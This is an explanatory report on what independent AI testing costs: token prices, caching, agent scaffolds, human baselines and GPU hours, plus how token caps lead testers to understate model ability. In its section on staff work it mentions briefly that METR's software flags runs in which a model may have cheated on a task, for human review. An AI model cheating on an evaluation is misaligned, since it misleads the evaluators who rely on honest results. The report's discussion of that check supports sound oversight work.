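# The cost of independent AI testing and its effect on which models are evaluated

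## What does an independent tester pay for when it tests a model?

Independent AI testing is the evaluation of AI models by organisations that did not build them. Developers test their own models and publish many of the results, but they also have products to sell. Independent testers provide a second measurement of how useful models are for ordinary tasks and of abilities that could be dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or carrying out AI research without human help.

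The best-known testers measure different things. METR, a non-profit research group in California, gives models software tasks and reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in mathematics, science and programming, and collects results that others have published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines advanced models for security risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares models on nine benchmarks, from coding to customer service, and records the cost of each result. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs new models on several benchmarks, combines the scores into one index, and tracks prices and speed.

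### What goes into the bill

Most of this testing consumes tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each is roughly a short word or part of one. Testers usually reach a model through its API, the paid interface through which outside programs send it requests, and the developer charges by the token. OpenAI sets separate rates for input (what the model reads), cached input and output (what the model writes). Output costs five times as much as input on the current flagship models of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also bill as output the reasoning tokens that a model produces while working towards an answer, even when they hide those tokens from the user.

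An exam-style benchmark needs one request per question, but testing an agent takes many requests per task, because an agent is a model that works through a series of steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and manages the steps. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and the token budget is the most tokens the tester lets the model use in a run.

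With those terms, the cost of testing one model is:

> tasks × runs per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + machines + costs that do not depend on the number of runs

The tester chooses how many tasks to use and how many times to run each. It repeats tasks because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The developer sets the two prices. The token counts depend partly on the model, since some models reason at much greater length than others, and partly on the scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the best one. All of these copies read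 and write tokens. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), small scaffold choices can multiply the cost of an agent benchmark by ten.

Question-and-answer tests are cheap even when repeated many times. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, which produces 3,168 answers. If a model used 10,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the total would be about 32 million output tokens. That would cost about $1,300 at $40 per million tokens, the price of the most expensive flagship models. But Epoch AI leaves some of the more realistic benchmarks to outside groups, partly because, it says, running them itself would be prohibitively expensive.

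### Why agents read the same text over and over

A model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the scaffold resends the instructions, everything the model has written and everything its tools have returned. The input term therefore grows much faster than the transcript.

Suppose an agent starts from 4,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds another 4,000, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. By the fiftieth step, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 5.1 million tokens of input because it processes the whole transcript again at each step. At $8 per million tokens, the input price of Anthropic's flagship Claude Fable 5.2, the input costs $40.80, while the 100,000 tokens of output cost $4.00.

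Prompt caching removes most of the charge for the repetition. The developer stores the processed form of the transcript so far, and when the next request opens with the same text, its system reuses the stored version and processes only the new text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price for Claude Fable 5.2 of $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. In the example, writing the 200,000 new tokens costs $2.00 and reading the 4.9 million repeated ones costs $0.98. This reduces the input bill from $40.80 to $2.98, which is less than the cost of the output.

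That is the best case for caching, and some runs will fall short of it. By default, the stored text expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If an agent spends half an hour training a neural network, the cache expires and the tester pays to write the entire transcript again. Late in the run above, one such lapse would cost $2.00, as much as all the ordinary writes together. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, at twice the normal input price for writing. A scaffold that edits earlier parts of the transcript loses everything cached after the edit. On models that keep their earlier reasoning in the transcript, those reasoning tokens count as input each time the model reads them.

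### A ceiling for one METR evaluation

METR, for example, launches six runs for each task, or about 1,000 runs for each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave the budget as something like 8 million tokens per run in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He was speaking in late September 2025, and the episode came out in January 2026. If the budget counts every token the model reads or writes, 1,000 runs can use at most about 8 billion tokens.

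Anthropic's *Pricing* gives current rates for a flagship and for a cheap model. In early December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 and $0.50, rising to $0.50 and $2.50 for any request whose prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, which a long agent run can easily reach. Here is what 8 billion tokens would come to if all of them fell into a single category:

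| All 8 billion tokens billed as | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | Claude Haiku 5.5, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $320,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Input, no caching | $64,000 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Cache reads | $1,600 | $80 | $400 |

The upper bound for the flagship is $320,000, but no real evaluation comes close to that because an agent's input is far larger than its output. The uncached input row gives a better upper bound for most purposes. A thousand runs like the 50-step example would cost about $45,000 without caching and about $7,000 with it.

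Even $7,000 would be the cost only if every run were long, and METR's tasks vary enormously in length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version of the suite, in which 66 of the 170 tasks were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. No model needs millions of tokens for that. On the longer tasks, Rein said, agents typically take between 10 and 50 actions, and a run ends when the agent submits an answer, even if it has budget left.

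Other factors raise the cost. The budget of 8 million tokens isn't fixed, and METR gave GPT-5 16 million, twice as many. The calculation also covers only one set of runs with no restarts, but METR says it often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

Developers offer discounts to customers who can wait for replies, but these are harder to use when testing agents. Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in bulk for later processing, and OpenAI takes 30% off if it may take up to two hours to reply. A tester can easily use these discounts for a set of exam questions. An agent, however, needs each reply before it can take its next step, so a run of 50 steps at up to two hours each could take more than four days.

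### Grading and machines

Grading costs almost nothing when a short program can check the answer, and METR designs its tasks to be graded this way. When the work is too open-ended for that, testers often use a second model as judge and pay for its tokens as well. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 grading criteria. Hugging Face puts the cost of grading at $66 per paper with o3-mini, a small model, as judge and about $830 with the larger o1. Grading all 20 papers therefore costs $1,320 with o3-mini or about $16,600 with o1.

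The agent also needs a computer to work on. This costs little for ordinary programming. OpenAI rents out a container (an isolated virtual workspace) with four gigabytes of memory at $0.12 per 20 minutes, or $2.88 for eight hours. The cost is much higher when the task involves training models. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, allows eight hours on each, with between one and six of Nvidia's H100 processors. One pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 processor-hours, which Hugging Face converts to $140 to $840. Six runs per task would bring that to between $840 and about $5,000. Neither caching nor using a cheaper model reduces this cost, because the hardware's hourly price is the same whichever model is running.

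### Costs that come before the first run

A tester first needs tasks, and Rein called creating them the most expensive and difficult part of METR's current work. Someone has to invent each task or adapt one from real work, build the environment, write the scoring code and check that the task is possible. METR checked this by having people complete every task at least once.

To measure time horizons, a tester also needs a reliable figure for how long each task takes a human. METR gets this from baselines, in which it pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For HCAST, the largest of METR's task sets, the people were outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices so that staff could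 check for cheating. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Of roughly 460 attempts, 286 produced a usable time, but the tester still has to recruit and supervise people for the others.

Rein guessed from memory that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands. A rough check supports the upper part of his range. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, reports that the experts who wrote and checked GPQA's questions were paid about $100 an hour. At that rate, 2,529 hours would cost around $250,000, although the rate comes from a different project and the hours include RE-Bench as well as HCAST.

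Human time is also the cost that rises most directly with task difficulty. One eight-hour attempt at $100 an hour costs $800, while an agent run that reads 8 million uncached tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $64. At that hourly rate, a week-long task would cost $4,000 per attempt. Rein added that long tasks call for rarer specialists, who charge more and fail more often, and on METR's longer tasks its baseliners' success rate was often below 50%. Getting three usable times for a single week-long task could therefore take six or more attempts and cost $24,000 or more.

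Testers save money where they can, and this affects what they measure. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates instead of measured times for 21 of their tasks. They also report that very few of their tasks heavily penalise a single mistake, partly because baselines for such tasks would have been more expensive to collect. Single mistakes often matter more in real work, so this saving made the task suite slightly less realistic.

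Other groups spend money on experts' time. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, used 24 experts with research experience in the field of their task, and at least two attempted each task. Before they started, the project paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of reading and for a short literature review. The reading alone came to between 96 and 384 paid hours.

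A tester can reuse its tasks and human times for every later model, so their cost per model falls as it tests more models. Spread over the 16 models in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, $250,000 comes to about $15,600 each, and METR has kept using the same task sets since. But the tasks become less useful as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already pass almost everything in it, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Continuing the series means buying longer tasks, which cost more.

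Free software helps hold these costs down. METR and Epoch AI both run their evaluations on Inspect, an open-source platform, so neither has to build and maintain all of its own testing software. Rein said Inspect comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute.

The remaining cost is staff work, which each new model requires regardless of the number of runs. METR's staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves. They then look for the setup in which the model shows its full ability, a step called elicitation. They try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's skill. After the main runs, software flags attempts in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them by hand. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

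Elicitation also uses tokens. A METR researcher tested whether the developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, would raise the scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This took a new measurement of each model, then a third with the token budget raised to 32 million. Neither scaffold made a statistically significant difference, and the larger budget barely changed the result. That gives METR some grounds for keeping its default scaffolds on later models and skipping the extra measurements. METR still has to do the setup and checking by hand, which takes about as much effort for a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens as for one at $8.

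## How much does it cost to test one model, and how has that changed?

Published costs of running one model through a set of benchmarks range from about $80 to more than $10,000. Both the models and the tests have changed since 2022, so a total means little unless the reader knows which test it covers.

One of the earliest detailed accounts of testing costs covers HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios that a Stanford research centre released in 2022. Hugging Face reports that API fees ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001, a small programming model, to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from the company AI21. Models with openly released weights had no API fee but took 540 to 4,200 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 each on average. These models answered without reasoning at length first, so the cost depended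 mainly on the test's length and the developer's price.

### How reasoning tokens raise the bill

In 2025 Artificial Analysis disclosed what it had spent on running seven popular benchmarks, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. Testing GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning tokens, cost $109 and produced around 5.5 million tokens. Testing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $2,767 and produced more than 44 million tokens.

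The o1 bill was higher because o1 produced eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o and OpenAI charged more for each one. At GPT-4o's price per token, the extra tokens would have raised the bill from $109 to about $870. This is a slight overestimate, because part of the $109 paid for reading the questions, which were the same for both models. The higher price per token accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

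Small reasoning models were much cheaper to test, at $141 for o1-mini and $345 for o3-mini at its highest effort setting. Even so, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or roughly $430 for each reasoning model and less than $30 for each of the others.

More recently, higher token use raised the cost of testing without any rise in token prices. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept input and output prices the same and cut the price of cache reads by three quarters. The average cost per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index still rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Without the cut to cache-read prices, the cost would have risen 64%.

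Users can also set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. At the lowest of five settings, Fable 5.1 generated 13.1 million tokens over the whole index and scored 58. At the highest, it generated 143.7 million and scored 66. Claude Opus 5.5 gained far more from the extra effort. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score rose from 35 at the lowest setting to 58 at the highest, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to pay for the top setting or one near it. With Fable 5.1, the second-highest setting would have been a reasonable way to save money, since it scored 65 for $2.72 per task.

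### Agents

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages $1.84 per run, a little under $500 for each model on each benchmark, and about $4,400 per model. An independent reproduction that Hugging Face cites cost $46,000, so the total seems about right. The $40,000 covered only one attempt at each task, and a tester who repeats every task pays several times as much.

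Individual bills could be far from the average. Hugging Face collected the range for each benchmark from the live leaderboard in April 2026. One pass through GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that can browse the web and open files, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. The $2,829 figure leaves out any savings from caching. One pass through a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported faults in real software, cost between $4 and $1,600.

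Expensive runs often did no better than cheap ones. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5 at medium effort with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, one agent built on o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while a different agent cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

Both the model and the scaffold differ in the Online Mind2Web comparison, so it can't show which one raised the cost. Hugging Face also describes a $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent setups on identical tasks, so the cost of testing one setup is a poor guide to the cost of testing another.

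More reasoning didn't reliably help these agents either. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher effort settings lowered accuracy in most of their runs. A year later, though, Artificial Analysis measured large gains from higher effort for Opus 5.5. Both results could well be correct, since the models are a generation or more apart and the scaffolds differ, so a tester has to check whether the top setting is worth paying for.

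### Tests that need GPUs

In OpenAI's MLE-bench, an AI agent trains models for 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours on a GPU for each. One attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 per hour. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Hugging Face estimates the total cost at roughly $5,500, so hardware and tokens each accounted for about half.

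Hugging Face estimates that testing one agent on PaperBench, which has 20 papers to reproduce, costs about $9,500. Most of the money goes on tokens. An agent based on o1 used about $400 worth per paper, or $8,000 in total, and grading with the cheaper judge made up most of the rest. Twelve hours of GPU time per paper adds only $360 in total. Because many groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that leaves out running the code and costs about $4,200.

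Both estimates use models from the o1 generation. The tokens in the MLE-bench example would cost about $1,600 at Claude Fable 5.2's uncached prices, instead of about $2,800. But the hardware would still cost $2,700, and a current flagship might well use more tokens than o1-preview did.

### The models of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the most regular cost figures for new models. In June 2026, it began reporting a cost per task and counting the discount for cached input (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Before that change, a full run of its index cost $9,940 on Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 on Claude Opus 4.8, according to the news site The Decoder. About $2,200 of the Fable 5 total went to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which was more than the exam had cost on any earlier model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

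In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the total cost of testing GPT-6 Astra at $3,013.30. That total includes the caching discount but the Fable 5 total doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Version 5 of the index, from late October, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a cost of $26.54 per task on this version for Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives $0.14 per task for Muse Ember, a small model from Meta. Fable 5.2 therefore costs about 190 times as much to test. Its input and output prices are 80 times Muse Ember's, so it must also have used at least twice as many tokens per task.

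Price lists are an unreliable guide to these costs. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same basic input and output prices and the same score of 36, yet Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41 per task, nearly three times as much as Muse Ember. Models that cost more per task don't always score higher. Meta's larger Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task and scores 44, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Sol's cost per task at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24, or just under a dollar.

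The cost per task is averaged using each evaluation's weight in the index, so multiplying it by the number of tasks doesn't give the total cost. The token counts allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens across the index. The output cost $11,000 at $40 per million tokens. If every input token had been a cache read at $0.20 per million, the input would have added $5,660, for a total of about $16,700. The true figure is probably higher, because new text costs more than cache reads. Without caching, the input alone would have cost about $226,000.

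If total bills vary in proportion to the cost per task, running the same index on Muse Ember costs something like $100.

The table puts the main bills in order of date. Each one covers a single model or agent.

| Date | Test and model | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HELM, 42 scenarios, API models | $85 to $10,926 | Hugging Face |
| 2024 | MLE-bench, one attempt at 75 competitions, o1-preview | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
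| 2025 | Seven benchmarks, GPT-4o | $109 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| 2025 | Seven benchmarks, o1 | $2,767 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| 2025 | PaperBench, 20 papers, o1 | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| 2025 | Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine benchmarks, average per model | about $4,400 | calculated from Kapoor and Stroebl |
| April 2026 | GAIA, one pass, cheapest to most expensive agent | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
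| June 2026 | Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5, no caching discount | $9,940 | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Intelligence Index version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra | $3,013 | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Intelligence Index version 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | about $16,700 or more | calculated from Artificial Analysis |

### Why testing gets dearer while ability gets cheaper

Over the same years, the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score, such as GPT-4's on PhD-level science questions, fell quickly. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on research at Epoch AI, Cottier reported that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score and the benchmark.

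Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a much slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold per year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time. Their data covered three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software engineering, from April 2024 to November 2025. They had so little data for software engineering that their estimate for it is compatible with no fall.

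They attribute the gap with earlier estimates partly to what they measured. The price per token can fall while the cost of an answer rises, because newer models use more tokens per answer. Earlier estimates also included 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. The slower rate of decline is more useful to testers because they have to pay for the whole benchmark.

Comparing costs at different scores can mislead. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost $200 per task on its low setting and scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. About six months later, the released o3 cost $0.50 per task but scored only 60.8%. The cost fell 400-fold, but an unknown part of that drop came from accepting a lower score.

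Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model at any given time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year. The exact rate is uncertain because the range is wide and their data contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all the models in their data, average costs stayed level or rose more slowly.

The two trends are compatible because they track different models. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of computation falls 10-fold, but gaining one more percentage point on a benchmark takes 100 times as much computation. The new record then costs 10 times as much as the old one did, even though reaching the old score now costs a tenth of what it used to.

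Costs on the Intelligence Index changed similarly within a few weeks. In late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at $6.24 per task. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched that score for just under $1 per task. Over the same period, the highest score rose from 58 to 65, and the top-scoring model's cost per task rose from $10.04 (Claude Opus 5.5) to $26.54 (Claude Fable 5.2).

Lower token prices did not prevent that rise. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its input and output prices by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The cost per task still doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54, which implies the new model used roughly two and a half times as many tokens.

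A model with higher token prices can also use fewer tokens, which offsets part of the price difference. GPT-6 Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's cost per task as $3.26, against $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is only about 1.6 times as high, so GPT-6 Astra must have used fewer tokens per task.

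Testers also raise their own costs by switching to harder tests. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra's cost per task at maximum effort as $1.67 on the version of the index in use when the model was released in September, $3.26 at the end of that month, and $6.24 on version 5 in late October. The model and its token prices stayed the same, but the tests changed. For example, version 5 dropped a set of short coding problems and added 132 tasks in real software projects, each run three times, and 70 scientific research tasks for agents. The average task therefore became longer and used more tokens.

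A tester could avoid this increase by keeping the old tests, but old tests can stop separating the leading models, which is why Artificial Analysis removed one benchmark in June 2026. Testers of flagship models therefore benefit little from the falling price of a given level of ability, unless they keep measuring abilities that the best models already have.

Cottier guessed that testing new abilities thoroughly and promptly would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. At $16,700 per model, a million dollars would pay for about 60 runs of the current Intelligence Index, so his figure is plausible for a tester that covers many flagships or uses several large test suites. He thought the expense was worthwhile because abilities that first appear in costly models soon become cheap and widely available. A tester that waited until ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out could have measured the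 same score in GPT-6.2 Sol for about a seventh of the cost, but by then everyone else could also buy that ability at the lower price.

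## Why do long agent tasks cost so much, and what does a spending cap hide?

Longer tasks raise the bill in two ways. The agent takes more steps, and at each step it reads a longer history. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives a formula for the total. If each step adds t tokens to the transcript and the run lasts n steps, the number of input tokens is:

> t × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 4,000 tokens, a 50-step run uses 5.1 million input tokens, as in the earlier example. A 100-step run uses 20.2 million and a 200-step run uses 80.4 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of input tokens.

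The transcript can't grow indefinitely, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Testers therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier steps and continues from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set compaction to begin once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. In the example, the agent would reach that length about every 32 steps. If the summaries were short, it would read about 66,000 tokens per step on average, and the 200-step run would need about 13 million input tokens instead of 80 million. Once compaction begins, the total number of input tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps.

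Even with caching, rereading is often the largest item in a coding agent's bill. *TraceLab* (2026) priced real coding sessions at the developers' published rates and attributed 59.5% of the cost to rereading, 29.2% to new input and 11.2% to output. Output cost more than input in the 50-step example, but the model in that example wrote 2,000 tokens per step, compared with a median of 214 in the real sessions.

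Those prices put cached text at about a tenth of the normal input rate. Anthropic now charges a fortieth of the normal rate for Claude Fable 5.2, which would cut rereading to about 27% of the same bill. But some agents barely benefit from caching. According to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), agents that rearrange their context at every turn, as some research agents do, can reuse 1% or less of the stored text.

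The median session in *TraceLab* cost $0.61, but the mean was $9.70 and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. A tester who adds a few very long tasks to a suite of short ones can expect those few to make up most of the bill.

### Human time as a guide to token use

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares token use with task length on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. For each task, the researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and plotted its token count against the time a skilled human would need. The METR data cover 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber data cover 11 released between April 2025 and April 2026. Using only that run removes much of the waste, so the token count is closer to the minimum that the task requires.

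The points scatter widely around a power law, in which token use is proportional to human time raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work.

These two statements don't fit together. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1.0 would turn 5,000 tokens into 12 million. Getting from thousands to billions takes an exponent of about 1.8, or about 1.5 if "thousands" means nearly ten thousand and "billions" means just one billion. AISI describes the work behind the fit as forthcoming, so any explanation is a guess. Perhaps the exponent describes the cheapest runs and the round numbers describe typical ones. Or AISI may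 have fitted human time against tokens, in which case an exponent of 0.7 would mean that tokens grow as human time to the power of about 1.4.

The difference matters a lot in dollars. Suppose an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens. With caching, the 50-step example cost about $7 for 5.2 million tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, or $1.34 per million. One run at a 40-hour task would then cost:

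| How token use grows | Tokens for 40 hours of work | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 | 13 million | $18 |
| Exponent of 1.0 | 40 million | $54 |
| AISI's round number for a week | 1 billion | $1,340 |

Even $1,340 is only a third of the $4,000 that one human attempt would cost at $100 an hour.

One long task supports the lower estimates of how fast token use grows with task length. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a one-hour task uses 1 million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 predicts 20 million for a 20-hour task. If token use grew a thousandfold between a one-hour task and a 40-hour task, the 20-hour task would need about 270 million.

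AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks. That is closer to the higher estimate, but the model may have used far more tokens than it needed.

The data behind the fit can't answer the question, because few of the runs could have gone on long enough. AISI generally stopped its cyber runs at 50 million tokens, and METR's usual budget is about 8 million. Those limits may also have flattened the fitted line, because the data exclude any success that would have needed more tokens than the budget allowed.

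Human time is a much weaker guide to token use when tasks are of similar length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Experts had estimated how long each task would take a developer, and they expected only three to take more than four hours. The rank correlation between these estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly 7% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

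Token use could differ by as much as 30 times between two runs at the same task, although the largest of a model's four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and they did not succeed more often. AISI's relation can therefore help a tester plan a suite of tasks that range from minutes to days, but it is a poor guide to the cost of any one task.

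### What a low cap leaves out

A uniform spending cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. The tester then records a failure on a task the agent might have completed with a larger budget.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured how often this happens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on private cyber exercises with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per run. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size required twice as many tokens as the one before.

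Individual runs were affordable. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. McFadyen and colleagues describe a suite of 71 such tasks, each run five times. At $10 per run, the suite would cost $3,550 per model. Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns and paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Longer exercises benefited even more from larger budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A run at the larger budget cost about $80. In later tests of five models on The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Anthropic's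 Mythos Preview at a high one.

Results in other fields are less consistent. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than most published evaluations allow and measured the average gain over the top of the usual range:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
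| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are small because by 7 or 16 million tokens, an agent has already made most of the improvement that more tokens can bring. Gains are larger when the starting budget is lower. *More compute, more capability*, also from AISI, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A cap on software tasks therefore lowers performance much only if the cap is low.

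The gain on FrontierMath is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends partly on generous rules. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct. The average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Most people who ask a model a hard academic question can't tell it when it is wrong, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. But on software and cyber tasks, an agent can often check its own work, for example by running the code.

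*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study from outside AISI, tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept producing better solutions throughout that range, but each tenfold increase in budget eventually added less than the one before.

METR, by contrast, saw almost no change when it raised the budget to 32 million tokens for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5's time horizon is between two and four hours, so at roughly 1 million tokens per hour, METR's normal budget of 16 million was probably ample. It may not be ample for a model that can do 16-hour tasks.

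### Newer models lose more under the same cap

AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. If the most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost $60, a run at 2.5 million would cost about $3 at the same rate, so a tester using the smaller budget would save at most $57 per run but could understate ability sevenfold.

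The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. In February 2026, AISI used the cap of 2.5 million tokens to estimate that the cyber horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens. The Decoder gives the doubling time for those models as 40 to 50 days with the larger cap and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

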